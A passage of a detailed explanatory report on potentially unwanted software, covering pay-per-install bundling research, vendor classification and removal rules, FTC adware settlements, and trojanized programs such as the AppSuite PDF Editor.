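Sometimes this ignorance is real, because the advertiser may see only that a network delivered a thousand installations. But Thomas and colleagues found evidence that many of the companies knew what they were doing. About 20% of the distinct offers came with instructions not to install on computers that had particular antivirus products, with an average of 3.6 product families on each list. Advertisers specified these lists, and the networks' downloaders enforced them. Some offers also checked for virtual machines, which security researchers use for testing. The researchers thought these checks were more likely meant to evade detection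 than to stop affiliates from faking installations, because they appeared together with the antivirus checks.

The networks also changed file formats to avoid detection. When Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns people about dangerous downloads, began checking executable files for unwanted software, the networks switched to compressed files. When Google extended its checks, they moved to less common formats and later to password-protected archives, with instructions for opening them. A company that does this can't plausibly claim it didn't know its downloads were unwelcome.

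Publishers made responsibility even harder to trace by using many names. Kotzias and colleagues grouped software by the names on its digital signatures, which are supposed to identify the publisher, and linked 103 names to the company Yontoo and 48 to IronSource. The researchers describe using many names as a way to evade detection. By contrast, in a direct deal such as Oracle's agreement to distribute the Ask toolbar with Java, both companies know what they are bundling and where the installations come from.

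### What the two studies measured

Thomas and colleagues wrote programs that imitated the downloaders' requests, and ran them every hour from January 2015 to January 2016. They collected 446,852 offers for 1,211 distinct products from four large networks. They then ran the software in an isolated environment and looked it up on VirusTotal, which checks files against dozens of antivirus products.

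The networks distributed about 160 families of software in an average week, and at least one antivirus product flagged 59% of them as unwanted. One detection is a lenient threshold, but the differences between networks are still informative. The share flagged was 85% at InstallMonetizer and 20% at OpenCandy, which mostly carried games and antivirus products. OpenCandy's download pages stayed up for a median of 220 days, the whole period of observation, while Outbrowse's lasted 45 minutes. The companies had the same basic business model, so paid bundling doesn't require constant evasion.

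The study's estimate that pay-per-install networks drove over 60 million download attempts a week combines two types of Safe Browsing warnings: an average of 35 million about downloads and 28 million about web pages that commonly distributed such software. Someone who saw a page warning may never have tried to download anything, so the total isn't an exact count of download attempts. The comparison with malware is more reliable, since warnings of both types were roughly three times as common for unwanted software as for malware. For the four networks alone, the researchers counted at least 3.5 million downloads a week, and the number seemed to be falling.

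Of the 15 unwanted families that Google's Chrome cleanup tool found most often, 14 were being distributed through paid installations on the four networks. The tool couldn't identify how any particular copy had arrived, so some copies may have come from elsewhere.

Kotzias and colleagues found software from PUP publishers on 54% of the 3.9 million Windows computers they studied. Their records covered January 2013 to July 2014 and came from users of Symantec antivirus software who had agreed to share data.

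They call the 54% figure a lower bound because they ignored unsigned programs, but their method could also overcount. They treated a signed file as a PUP if at least four antivirus products flagged it, and a publisher as a PUP publisher if more than 5% of its examined files met that test. Every program signed by such a publisher then counted as a PUP. BitTorrent, for example, was classed as a PUP publisher although 60% of its examined files didn't meet the test. Some of the 54% may therefore have had only a program that few antivirus vendors flagged.

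The researchers looked for the networks by mapping which publishers' programs installed which others. A publisher whose software installs many other companies' programs is probably selling installations, and one whose software arrives through many other companies is probably buying them. Networks both buy and sell installations. After checking the likely candidates by hand, the researchers identified 24 networks. The largest, Perion, had software on a million of the computers, more than the graphics company NVIDIA.

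The 24 networks accounted for 7.3 million PUP downloads, about 18% of the total of 40.1 million. The study describes this as over a quarter of the total, but that share applies only to the 28.6 million downloads in which the installing program had a signature. Other PUPs were responsible for 21.2 million of those 28.6 million downloads, or 74%, though the study reports 65%. On either figure, most of the PUPs with a known source arrived through another PUP.

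PUP distribution overlapped little with malware distribution. The researchers found only 5,586 cases in which a PUP downloaded malware from the families they tracked. Price may be one reason, because criminal networks charged at most $0.18 per computer to install software silently.

### The trade since 2016

Both studies describe Windows about a decade ago, so their figures don't show how large the trade is in 2026. Later work on phones suggests that much can change with the platform. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020) used a security vendor's records from 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. Between 10% and 24% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app, a category that included malware. The study compared pay-per-install with other routes, including web downloads, restored backups and preinstalled apps, and found that most apps came from Google's store.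 The 10% to 24% range isn't directly comparable with the 54% on Windows, because the Android study covered a much shorter period and counted encounters with apps rather than installations.

Vendors' current rules are some evidence of which practices still worry them, but not of how common those practices are. Microsoft's criteria still included bundling in April 2026. AppEsteem's August 2026 rules also cover programs that are free if the user accepts a second program that "borrows" the computer's resources, such as its internet connection. The publisher must explain the benefits and costs on the same scale, for example in dollars per month. The second program must show when it is borrowing and let the user stop it immediately. Users may find this bargain harder to judge than a toolbar, because borrowing a connection doesn't by itself put anything on the screen.

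### One answer for each offer

AppEsteem's rule ACR-071 requires that users can accept or decline each offer independently, so a screen that accepts eight programs with one click fails. AppEsteem raised the rule to Deceptor level in October 2017, which meant that breaking it could get a program blocked. It did so after finding download managers and bundlers "grouping" their offers behind a single accept button.

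A bundler could comply with ACR-071 by showing eight screens in a row, which might only wear the user down. ACR-053 therefore requires a way to skip the remaining offers if there are more than two. ACR-013 forbids unrelated offers that interrupt an installation and require an answer, unless the user has just agreed to see them. The request for that agreement must stand alone, name the offer provider, explain the risks and make clear that the user can finish the installation without agreeing. If the converter's installation fails or the user cancels it, ACR-075 forbids the bundler from installing anything else.

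These rules make the offer screen much better evidence of what the user wanted. They don't prevent a false statement from bringing the user there, so AppEsteem also has rules for advertising. ACR-003 forbids misleading people into thinking that something on their system is out of date, and it applies to advertisements for a program as well as to the program itself. The fake Flash warning would violate it. But ACR-019, the general requirement that publishers control who markets their programs, is only a condition of certification. A publisher that supervises its affiliates badly can fail certification without being put on the Deceptor list, unless the affiliates break a more serious rule.

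### Should a clean program suffer for a dishonest distributor?

Under McAfee's policy, if a publisher or its distributors use objectionable methods, McAfee may detect other versions of the program, or all of them. This is because a scanner that examines a program's file can't determine whether the user agreed to install it. One person might download the toolbar from its publisher's website after reading a clear description, and another might get an identical copy through a fake Flash warning.

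A security product could record where each file came from, but the record would often be incomplete. Of the 8 billion events that Kotzias and colleagues analyzed, only 90 million identified the program that had installed the file, and 1.1 million included a web address. Even a complete record of addresses wouldn't show what the user had seen on a web page.

The argument for detecting every copy is strongest when the toolbar's publisher pays for the installations. The publisher chose the network, profits from each accepted offer, and can stop paying. If vendors excused publishers whenever an affiliate lied, publishers would have little reason to find out what their affiliates were doing. Thomas and colleagues concluded that advertisers, affiliates and networks all bear responsibility. People who installed the toolbar because of a false warning also need protection, even if it causes no problems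 once it's running.

But detecting every copy also affects people who knowingly chose the program, and it can punish a publisher that did nothing wrong. An affiliate may wrap a popular free program without asking its author. Thomas and colleagues use a website that hosts the free video player VLC as their example of an affiliate. Flagging every copy of VLC because such a site put it in a bad bundle would make no sense. The author didn't pay for the distribution and may have no practical way to stop it. A company could be in a similar position if someone else alters its AI model and ships it inside another product. AppEsteem's ACR-107 instead requires the bundler to have authorization for the programs it carries and to honor requests to stop.

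In 2015 antivirus vendors seem to have been reluctant to blame well-known programs for how they were distributed. The browser Opera appeared in all four networks that Thomas and colleagues monitored, on 340 days of the year, and codes in its download links suggested that Opera was buying installations directly. Skype appeared in two networks, on 176 days. No antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged either program, although the same networks distributed dozens of programs that vendors did flag. Vendors may have judged Opera and Skype by what they did after installation. They may also have been more careful with well-known programs, since blocking Skype would have annoyed many customers. The detection counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

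McAfee's rule seems fair if a publisher buys installations, learns that its distributors are deceiving people and keeps paying them. It seems unfair if someone unconnected to the publisher has wrapped the program in another installer, or if the publisher ends the arrangement as soon as it learns of the deception. In those cases a vendor can often block the network's downloader and leave the program alone. This stops new installations through that downloader without removing the program from people who chose it. It doesn't help people who already have the program because of a false warning, but a vendor could tell them it is there and offer to remove it.

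## User control and removal

Someone who fully understood the terms when they agreed to the toolbar may still not want it six months later, perhaps because it slows the browser down or because they no longer use the converter it came with. Vendors therefore also require that users be able to see when a program is running, stop it, undo the changes it made and remove it.

Being able to control and remove a program also helps people who never really agreed to install it. Someone who scrolled past the license can undo most of the damage if the toolbar is easy to find and remove. But under the Anti-Spyware Coalition's definition, neither easy removal nor consent makes up for the lack of the other.

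### Seeing, stopping, undoing and removing

Users can't control or remove a program they don't know is there. McAfee accepts several signs that a program is running, such as an icon in the corner of the taskbar, an entry in the browser's list of add-ons or a line in Task Manager. AppEsteem is stricter about programs that keep running after the user closes their window. Under ACR-084, a Deceptor-level rule, these programs must notify the user that they are still active, unless their purpose requires them to run all the time, as an antivirus program's does. For software that shows advertisements elsewhere on the computer, Microsoft requires each advertisement to carry the program's name and the uninstall entry to use the same name, so users can tell which program to remove.

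Under the heading "lack of control", Microsoft requires that users be able to start and stop software or otherwise revoke its authorization. Software fails this test if it keeps them from viewing or changing browser settings, opens browser windows without authorization, or redirects web traffic without notice and consent. Software that changes the browsing experience must also use the browser's "supported extensibility model", its official system for extensions. If a browser has no such system, other software shouldn't modify it. This rule matters because a browser lists its official extensions and gives the user a switch for each one. It would have no switch for a toolbar injected by a separate program, though the toolbar might look the same on the screen.

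Changes to settings can outlast the program that made them. McAfee requires software that changes key system settings, such as the home page or search provider, to reverse those changes when the user uninstalls it. Under AppEsteem's ACR-119, a Deceptor-level rule, uninstalling a program must end every way it earns money, so a toolbar that leaves its search provider in place could end up on the blocklist. A publisher whose program leaves other settings changed loses only its certification, and ACR-123 lets the publisher provide clear instructions for changing them back by hand.

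Restoring the old settings can override a choice the user made after installing the toolbar. If the toolbar replaced the search page in January and the user chose a different one in March, an uninstaller that brings back the page from before January undoes the user's choice. A careful uninstaller would restore only the settings that still have the value the toolbar gave them.

Microsoft requires software to provide a clear and straightforward way to uninstall or disable it. Software fails this requirement if it doesn't use standard features such as Add or Remove Programs, or if it shows confusing or misleading prompts during removal. The words "or disable" seem to allow a program that users can switch off but not delete. AppEsteem certifies only programs that users can remove completely.

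A standard uninstall entry matters because people look for one when they want to remove a program. PC Matic's *Direct Revenue*, a blog post by a security vendor, quotes internal e-mails that became evidence in a lawsuit against the adware company Direct Revenue. After the company listed its program in Add/Remove Programs, one e-mail read, "We are losing an INSANE number of users to Add/Remove programs". It is hard to find an innocent reading of this e-mail, even though PC Matic was hostile to the company and chose which e-mails to quote.

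### From nagging to self-repair

Some removal failures waste a few seconds, while others make it almost impossible to get rid of a program.

| Failure | Example | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging | The uninstaller asks three times whether the user is sure | Removal takes longer but works |
| Deception | The uninstaller falsely claims that the computer will slow down without the toolbar | The user may give up |
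| Leftover components | The toolbar disappears, but its updater still starts with the computer | Part of the program keeps running |
| Bundled parts that stay | The converter goes and the toolbar remains | The user has to find and remove a second program |
| Silent reinstallation | The toolbar returns after a restart | Removal has no lasting effect |
| Self-repair | A hidden process replaces the toolbar's files whenever someone deletes them | Ordinary removal fails, and the user may need a special tool |

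EnigmaSoft's *SpyHunter's Threat Assessment Criteria*, the rating model of another security vendor, rates nagging as a low risk and the last four failures in the table as high risks. AppEsteem is stricter about nagging. Its testers count the prompts, and more than one confirmation prompt from the program is a Deceptor-level violation. One prompt protects people who clicked "uninstall" by accident, but a second seems to protect only the publisher.

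Bundled parts are harder to judge because leaving them installed isn't always a failure. If the user accepted a toolbar only to get a free converter, it should go when the converter goes, and ACR-119 requires this. But a user who chose the toolbar separately because they liked it would be annoyed to lose it along with the converter. EnigmaSoft faults an uninstaller for not offering to remove bundled programs. Requiring an offer seems like the best general rule, since the publisher doesn't have to guess why the user has the toolbar.

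### Install, uninstall, restart, compare

An analyst can't see whether a user understood a notice, but can see whether a file is still on the disk. This makes removal the most objective of the criteria to check. A basic test takes five steps:

1. Record the state of a clean computer, including its files, startup entries, scheduled tasks, browser settings and registry (the database in which Windows keeps settings).
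2. Install the program, accept its offers and use it for a while, since some programs create more files as they run.
3. Uninstall it through the standard menu, counting the prompts and noting any claims they make.
4. Restart the computer, in case a leftover component starts again or restores the program.
5. Record the computer's state again and compare it with the first record.

AppEsteem's instructions to its testers are similar. Testers check that the program registered an uninstaller, and later look for program files, scheduled tasks and startup entries that could trigger a reinstallation. They also look for "trusted roots", certificates the computer relies on to verify the identity of websites. A leftover root certificate could let whoever holds its private key impersonate secure websites.

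Two analysts who run this test should get nearly the same list of differences, but they may disagree about how to interpret it. Windows changes its own files in the background, so some differences have nothing to do with the program. AppEsteem lets a publisher leave configuration information behind if the publisher tells the user, but requires the user's consent to leave executable files. Analysts still have to judge whether a prompt is misleading.

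The test can also miss delayed reinstallation. Some pay-per-install networks could set a program to stay dormant for 20 days, and a reinstaller with the same delay would pass a test that lasted an afternoon. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence than failing it, which is strong evidence against a program.

### The Zango and Direct Revenue settlements

The FTC applied similar ideas in two cases against adware companies. In November 2006 it announced a settlement with Zango, formerly 180solutions. The FTC said Zango's adware had reached US computers more than 70 million times and displayed more than 6.9 billion pop-up advertisements. Zango later sued the security vendor Kaspersky for blocking its software. The FTC also reached a settlement with Direct Revenue in February 2007.

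The FTC's allegations against Zango and Direct Revenue covered most of the items in the table. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2006) alleged that Zango gave its files names resembling those of system software, exaggerated the consequences of uninstalling, supplied uninstallers that didn't fully work, and installed code that could silently bring the adware back. The FTC's *Complaint* (2007) against Direct Revenue alleged that the company's contracts required distributors to write their software so that removing it would leave the adware behind. Where Direct Revenue offered its own removal tool, users had to follow a ten-step procedure that included downloading more software and turning off all third-party firewalls.

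The final orders had nearly identical terms on consent and removal. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) against Zango required "express consent" before any installation. Zango had to disclose the material terms clearly and prominently, before and separately from any license agreement, and the user had to click a button clearly labeled as starting the download or installation. Each advertisement had to name the program behind it and link to uninstall instructions.

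Zango also had to provide a "reasonable and effective" way to uninstall, through Add/Remove or another tool that users could easily find. The company could not make them visit a website, download anything else, turn off security software or give personal information to finish uninstalling.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) against Direct Revenue went further by defining "uninstall", a word that the Zango order used without a definition. Direct Revenue's uninstaller had to:

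- remove the program;
- remove all files, registry keys and components that came with the installation;
- remove those that the program generated later;
- restore those that it had altered;
- prevent reinstallation without notice and consent.

The FTC had used a similar definition in an October 2006 order against Odysseus Marketing. The company's Kazanon program was among the free downloads that allegedly carried Direct Revenue's adware.

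The orders restricted adware already on people's computers but did not require the companies to remove it. Zango could no longer use programs installed before 2006 to show advertisements or communicate with the computer, except for programs from Hotbar, another adware business. Direct Revenue faced the same ban for programs installed before October 2005, but could send up to three notices explaining how to remove the adware or opt back in. The FTC (2007) explained that if people ignored the notices, the adware would stay on their computers but remain inactive. This stopped the advertisements without making another change that users hadn't requested, but it left users to remove the adware themselves.

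Zango gave up $3 million and Direct Revenue $1.5 million. The FTC approved the Direct Revenue settlement 4–1. Commissioner Jon Leibowitz dissented because the payment apparently left the owners with more than $20 million from "a business model based on deceit".

In its adware cases, the FTC called the lack of a reasonable way to remove the software an unfair practice "in and of itself", separately from the complaints about installation. It reasoned that people had to spend time or money getting rid of the software and couldn't reasonably avoid this. This reasoning could apply even to a program someone had agreed to install.

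A software trade association worried that the Zango order would create a general standard for disclosure. The FTC (2007) replied that the extra disclosure requirements were specific to Zango's conduct. It spoke more broadly about removal, saying that one principle the case supported was that consumers must be able to uninstall or disable a program they don't want. However, neither company admitted breaking the law, and no court tested this reasoning in the settlements.

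### Programs that resist removal for good reason

Security software protects its own files and may restart itself when something shuts it down, because otherwise malware would delete it first. The worst adware resists removal in much the same way.

EnigmaSoft allows for this by counting self-repair as a high risk "except where necessary or appropriate", which gives publishers little guidance. A better test is whether the program resists its owner or only other programs. An antivirus program may block another program from deleting its files, but its owner should still be able to remove it through the standard menu. AppEsteem exempts antivirus software from part of its visibility rule, but not from its uninstall rules.

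Antivirus publishers may also warn people about the consequences of removal if the warning is true. Google and AppEsteem both forbid false or misleading claims that uninstalling will do harm. A publisher can accurately warn that its program will no longer protect the user, but a warning that the computer will have no protection may be false, because Windows normally turns its own antivirus back on when another is uninstalled.

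The person who wants to remove a parental-control program may be the child it is meant to restrict, and a filter that a child can easily uninstall doesn't work. If "the user" means the computer's owner or administrator, as in the Anti-Spyware Coalition's definition, the program can require the parent's password and still pass the removal test, as long as the analyst runs the test from the parent's account. A password requirement also seems compatible with McAfee's ban on demanding additional user information before removal, since McAfee's example is an e-mail address.

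Children still have a claim to know that they are being monitored, and AppEsteem's rule that monitoring software must disclose itself covers them too. AppEsteem reports that many keystroke loggers fail because their controls open only with a secret key combination known to the person who installed them. It seems reasonable that a parent can remove the program and the child can only see it. The same arrangement is much less comfortable when one adult monitors another on a shared computer. A notice lets the monitored adult stop using the computer, but not end the monitoring.

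The same question arises with anti-theft software, because a thief has the computer but no right to control it. McAfee generally doesn't block such tools, provided they don't otherwise break its rules. Its rules forbid software from impairing the user's ability to uninstall it, so the exemption makes sense only if the thief doesn't count as a user.

### Deleting a program and reversing its effects

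Deleting a toolbar's files does not necessarily undo the changes it made. The toolbar can be completely gone while its search page remains, or the old search page can be restored while the toolbar's updater keeps running. The order against Direct Revenue required the company both to remove what its software had added and to restore what it had altered.

A complete cleanup can also delete too much. Read literally, the order's definition covers every file the program generated. This is sensible for adware, but the files a video converter generates include the user's converted videos. A rule for ordinary software needs to separate the program's own files from the user's work.

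An uninstaller can't undo some of a program's effects. If the toolbar has already sent six months of browsing history to its publisher, removing it doesn't bring that history back. The Direct Revenue definition concerns only the user's computer. The Zango settlement didn't require the company to destroy data it had collected, but the FTC's later order against Sears did. AppEsteem says that publishers must not make money from a program after its removal, which might rule out selling the old browsing history, but its testers wouldn't detect a sale. They check only whether search settings have gone back to normal and whether programs that borrow the computer's resources are gone.

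Users can limit the damage from some disclosures, for example by changing a stolen password, but they have no similar remedy when their browsing history is disclosed. Easy removal is therefore a good reason to be more lenient about a changed search page, which the user can restore at any time, but not about a program that sends personal data as soon as it starts. The user's only effective chance to refuse that disclosure comes before the data leaves the computer.

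## The borders with malware and with dangerous tools

A toolbar that sends its user's browsing history to its publisher may be a PUP, depending on what the user agreed to, but one that sends saved passwords to a thief is malware regardless of the license terms. Security vendors have to decide where the user's agreement stops mattering. They also flag some programs whose users agreed to everything, such as a password cracker that the user sought out and knows how to use. Consent, disclosure and easy removal don't settle how to classify such a program, because it may harm someone other than its user.

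### Exaggerated faults and invented ones

Some "cleaner" programs, like the "speedup" utilities sold through pay-per-install networks, come very close to malware. The free version lists alarming errors that only the paid version will fix. Some of the errors may be real but trivial, such as settings left behind by a deleted program.

In February 2016 Microsoft began requiring cleaners to give details of what supposedly needed fixing, because a bare total of "errors" gave users nothing to check. Since 1 March 2018 it has also classed programs that display coercive messages as unwanted software, which its products detect and remove. Microsoft listed three signs of coercion:

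- the program reports errors in an exaggerated or alarming way, and the user must pay or do something else, such as take a survey, to have them fixed;
- it suggests that nothing else will correct the errors;
- it gives the user a limited time to act.

A program could show the last two signs even if every fault it reports is real. The 2016 rule helps users check a claim, while the 2018 rule also protects them from pressure.

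Microsoft defines rogue security software as malware that pretends to be security software but provides no protection, and says that it usually shows alerts about threats that don't exist. Unlike someone who overpays for a cleaner that exaggerates, someone who pays for rogue security software gets nothing and may stop looking for real protection. Microsoft's detection names reflect this difference, with "Rogue" listed as a type of malware and "Misleading" as a type of unwanted software.

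A program that only deletes a few temporary files but is advertised as an optimizer is harder to classify. Knowing the publisher's intent would help, but G DATA, a German antivirus company, warns in its PUP guidelines that intent can be difficult to prove, since misleading text may just be a bad translation. G DATA therefore checks whether the software works as advertised, the distributor's history, and the same company's other programs and website. If it concludes that a publisher misled people on purpose, it classifies the software as potentially unwanted.

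Vendors and researchers don't all agree on whether rogue software is malware or a potentially unwanted program (PUP). In their study of pay-per-install, Kotzias and colleagues count it as PUP and describe PUPs as "not outright malicious". The label makes little difference to Microsoft's customers, because Microsoft removes both malware and PUPs. It matters more to users of a product that removes malware but only warns about PUPs.

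### Exploits, disabled antivirus and hiding

Some behavior suggests malice regardless of the program's license. An exploit, for example, uses a flaw in a browser or other software to install a program without notifying the user or giving them a chance to refuse.

PUP publishers seem to have made little use of exploits, at least in the early 2010s. *Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) examined about 357,000 suspicious Windows files from several collections. One collection of about 11,000 files came from "drive-by downloads", web pages that silently install software on visitors' computers. According to its labels, it contained no PUPs.

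But an exploit is better evidence against whoever used it than against the program it installed. An affiliate who earns a fee for each installation could use a criminal method to install an ordinary toolbar. Check Point Research described a network that was distributing malware in early 2026, including SessionGate, a loader built to frustrate analysis. In the cases Check Point observed, SessionGate delivered potentially unwanted applications (PUAs). A vendor could reasonably classify the loader as malware and the program it delivers as a PUA.

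Disabling security software is harder to blame on a distributor, because the program or its updates do it. A video converter has no honest reason to turn off an antivirus product. Huntress' *When PUPs Grow Fangs*, an investigation by a security company, describes a case from March 2026. Vendors had long treated software from a company called Dragon Boss Solutions as adware or a PUP that hijacked browsers. Huntress found that the software's update mechanism was silently installing a script that did the following:

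- looked for products from Malwarebytes, Kaspersky, McAfee and ESET;
- ended their processes and ran their uninstallers without showing anything on the screen;
- checked for antivirus processes every tenth of a second for 20 seconds whenever the computer started;
- repeated the removal every 30 minutes;
- blocked the vendors' websites, which made reinstallation harder.

Huntress thought that at face value this was aggressive adware protecting its publisher's income. If so, the publisher may never have meant to steal anything, but it had left its users exposed to people who would. One version of the software looked for updates first at an unregistered web domain. Anyone could have registered the domain for about $10 and installed whatever they liked on every computer running that version.

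Huntress registered the domain itself, along with a backup domain from another version. In 24 hours, 23,565 IP addresses contacted its server for updates. This isn't an exact count of computers, and a request for updates doesn't show that the script had already removed the antivirus software on that machine. But it shows that anyone who bought the domain, for a small sum, could have sent ransomware to a great many people through a program that many vendors regarded as a nuisance.

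Microsoft is less strict about hiding from scanners. It classifies "evasion software", which tries to avoid detection or behaves differently when a security product is present, as PUA. But it also lists the "obfuscator", which hides its code and purpose, making it harder to detect, as a type of malware. The two definitions overlap, so a vendor could apply either to the same program.

Honest publishers also scramble their code to stop competitors from copying it, which is some reason for leniency. It is much harder to think of an honest reason for a converter to behave differently when an antivirus product is monitoring it. Evasion of this kind also makes a vendor's other observations less reliable. If a toolbar behaves well only while someone tests it, its clean removal in the laboratory is weak evidence that it will uninstall cleanly at home. A mild label therefore seems risky for evasion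 software unless an analyst has also read the code.

### The AppSuite PDF Editor

In the summer of 2025, many people who searched for a free PDF editor or an appliance manual saw advertisements for AppSuite PDF Editor. The program could edit PDF files, and it had a respectable website, a license agreement, a digital signature and an uninstaller, so it looked like a PUP at worst.

*Tamperedchef*, a report by the security company Truesec, dates the start of the campaign to 26 June. At first the editor seemed mostly harmless, although it regularly checked for updates. From 21 August, copies that contacted the operators' server received instructions that activated an information stealer. The 56-day delay is close to the usual 60-day length of a Google advertising campaign. Truesec suspects that the operators let the advertising campaign finish to get as many installations as possible before doing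 anything that would attract attention.

Hahn and Sorita (2025), two analysts at G DATA, unscrambled the program's code and worked out what it did:

1. After the user accepted the license, the installer downloaded the editor, which registered the computer with the operators' server and received an identification number.
2. The editor created two scheduled tasks. One waited 24 hours and 2 minutes before it ran, probably because automated test systems rarely wait a whole day.
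3. The other task repeatedly asked the server for instructions. These could make the program read, write or delete files, change the registry or download more software.
4. The delayed task fetched command templates from the server and ran them, so the operators could execute any command they liked. It could also extract the keys that protect passwords saved in the browser.

Only 17 of the 3,661 lines of unscrambled code opened the PDF editor's window, which just displayed a web page. Most of the rest were for the backdoor and advertising functions.

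Hahn and Sorita had no doubt that AppSuite was a trojan with a backdoor. The *TamperedChef* entry in Malpedia, a malware reference, dates their analysis to 28 August, a week after the stealer became active. Many vendors then still classified the program as potentially unwanted. Hahn and Sorita objected that "potentially unwanted" implies some people want the software, and asked who would knowingly accept a backdoor in exchange for a PDF editor. The operators had appealed even that milder classification, which suggests they expected to benefit from looking like an ordinary publisher.

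### What the mild label could cost

Someone who learns they have a PUP will probably uninstall it and think no more about it. AppSuite's uninstaller deleted the program's files and its two scheduled tasks, so the program could have done well in a simple removal test. Hahn and Sorita suspect the operators made the uninstaller work because a broken one would have undermined their appeal.

But removing the editor didn't make the computer safe. The backdoor sometimes created further scheduled tasks, and the operators could have used it to install other malware. Hahn and Sorita recommend erasing the drives and reinstalling the operating system if the backdoor's tasks have run. In *TamperedChef serves bad ads, with infostealers as the main course*, an analysis for Sophos, Shetty adds that users should consider all passwords stored in their browsers compromised. Someone told only about an unwanted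 PDF editor would have had no reason to do either.

The label also affects how quickly a company's security staff react. Truesec notes that many PUAs start automatically with the computer, so alerting on each one would make the few important alerts hard to spot. But a PUA alert can be worth investigating. Field Effect (2025) uncovered a wider malware campaign while examining a PUA that Microsoft Defender had flagged, and connected the campaign to the same wave of trojanized productivity tools.

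G DATA's products recorded 28,689 attempts to download AppSuite in a single week. Sophos found more than 300 affected computers at over 100 of its customers, in 19 countries. These figures don't show how many people a stronger label would have protected, because some users installed the program before any vendor had examined it, and others may have had products that blocked it under the milder name.

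### When is suspicion enough?

It's less clear that vendors were wrong to use a mild label in July 2025, when the stealer wasn't yet active. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, argues that adware and malware can look identical in the code and can be told apart only after someone misuses them. The ability to install anything the publisher chooses isn't enough to make a program malware, because ordinary updaters have it too, including those in every modern browser.

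But AppSuite had more than an ordinary updater. Its developers gave the backdoor's commands innocent names such as "partial update", scrambled the code, and included functions for extracting browser keys, none of which a PDF editor needs. If the early versions already had these features, an analyst who found them together could have justified calling the program a trojan before it stole any passwords. It is uncertain whether they did, because the program could replace its own code through updates.

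In *Two Trojan Families Trotting in Through Google Search Ads*, Kennedy (2026) classifies a downloader he calls SilentMare as malware, although he hasn't seen any final harm from it. SilentMare has spread inside PDF converters and ZIP tools since 2024. Kennedy could never retrieve anything from its operators' servers, so he doesn't know what they want.

This seems right for a program that combines hidden remote control with a false account of what it is. If vendors wait until they see damage, they label the program only after it has stolen passwords. Vendors that act earlier will sometimes condemn a publisher that was merely careless in designing its updater. That publisher can explain what the hidden functions are for and remove them, whereas a user can't get stolen data back.

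### Judging the program or the people behind it

*The history of AppSuite* (Walton, 2025) connects the people behind AppSuite to at least 26 code-signing certificates over seven years. Vendors had generally regarded their software as PUPs, a classification Walton thinks vendors should reconsider. According to Expel, the security company he works for, the operators mostly used the backdoor to install other programs and collect a fee for each one. These programs ranged from browser extensions to residential proxies, which send strangers' internet traffic through the user's connection.

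So the operators made money much as a pay-per-install affiliate does, but through a backdoor. This is one reason the label was hard to choose. An analyst who watched the editor install a browser extension would have seen typical PUP behavior, but the same mechanism could deliver a password stealer.

If vendors judge a program by its publisher, they should also re-examine the publisher's other products. Truesec links AppSuite's operators to two browsers, OneStart and Epibrowser, that spread in bundles as PUPs. It found that some copies of OneStart contacted the same servers as the malware. Hahn and Sorita could neither confirm nor rule out a connection with OneStart's own PDF editor, since the code was different. G DATA (2025) later reported that older versions of an extension supplied with OneStart contained code to install a shopping extension silently.

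Sophos still lists OneStart.ai as a PUA in its protections against the campaign. This is defensible if the label describes what that program does. Shared servers are a good reason to examine OneStart more closely, but they don't show that every copy contains a backdoor. A vendor that relabeled everything by association would need to be very sure it had identified the right people.

Even the malware's name is uncertain. Truesec called it TamperedChef, but The Hacker News' *TamperedChef Malware* (2025) carries a correction from Expel, which says the malware Truesec described belongs to another family, BaoLoader. Unit 42 uses "TamperedChef-style" for campaigns it attributes to three distinct groups. Its totals of over 4,000 samples and around 12,000 instances among its customers cover all three groups, not just AppSuite.

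### Counting votes when scanners disagree

Different security products can label the same program very differently. Unit 42 found that Calendaromatic, a working calendar application, let its operators install a second program remotely, and Unit 42 treats it as malware. ThreatDown, the business division of Malwarebytes, lists it as a PUP in *PUP Detections*. Trend Micro analyst Yambot describes another program as a PUA and notes that Kaspersky's name for it labels it a trojan.

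Researchers who need to sort hundreds of thousands of files can't investigate each disagreement by hand. Kotzias, Matic and their coauthors settled them by a vote:

1. They chose 13 keywords that indicate a PUP in a detection name, including "PUP", "PUA", "adware", "toolbar", "riskware" and "not-a-virus".
2. They selected the 11 antivirus engines that most often used one of these words.
3. They counted an engine's label as a vote for PUP if it contained a keyword, and otherwise as a vote for malware.
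4. They classified the file as PUP if it had at least as many PUP votes as malware votes.

Suppose four engines label a converter as adware, four label it as a trojan and three don't detect it. The vote is tied, so the converter counts as a PUP.

The researchers also classified whole groups of files that appeared to come from the same publisher, counting each engine's most common label for the group as one vote. This method classified 95% of the 142,513 signed files as PUPs, compared with 88% when they judged signed files one at a time. Under the group vote, a file that most engines label a trojan still counts as a PUP if most of the publisher's other files are adware.

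To test the group vote, the researchers examined 235 groups by hand and disagreed with the automatic result on 10 of them. Those 10 groups contained 890 files, or 0.64% of the manually labeled files. This suggests the method is consistent, but the test compares the vote with the researchers' own judgment. Vendors have no agreed definition that would allow a more independent test.

The method is also biased toward classifying programs as PUPs. It counts ties as PUP, and the researchers picked engines that often used PUP terms. They also treated "riskware" and "not-a-virus" as PUP terms, so they may have counted some tools that people had installed deliberately. This matters little for a rough estimate of how common PUPs are in a large collection.

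It matters much more for a single program. One careful analysis of the code should outweigh ten labels from vendors who haven't read it, but if most of the 11 engines had called AppSuite a PUA in August 2025, the vote would have made it a PUP even if another engine had found the backdoor. WithSecure's *TamperedChef* lists detections for the campaign under the names "Trojan" and "Backdoor", but two such votes could easily lose to six for PUA.

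Digital signatures also used to help distinguish PUPs from malware. In the 2015 study, the file-by-file vote classed 88% of signed files as PUP and 89% of unsigned files as malware. The sample contained only suspicious files, so a signature didn't show that a program was safe, but it suggested adware rather than a trojan. Unit 42's findings suggest that signatures are now much less useful for this. Almost all the initial programs in the trojanized campaigns it studied had legitimate signatures, from 81 organizations.

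Licenses, uninstallers and working features have also become weaker evidence that a program is legitimate, because trojan makers can supply all three. Unit 42 quotes the terms of one fake PDF tool, which warn that "additional services" may alter the user's browser settings. The operators of such programs seem to use these terms as legal cover. A security vendor that counts a license in a program's favor without checking what the software does gives them more reason to write one.

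### Tools that their users want

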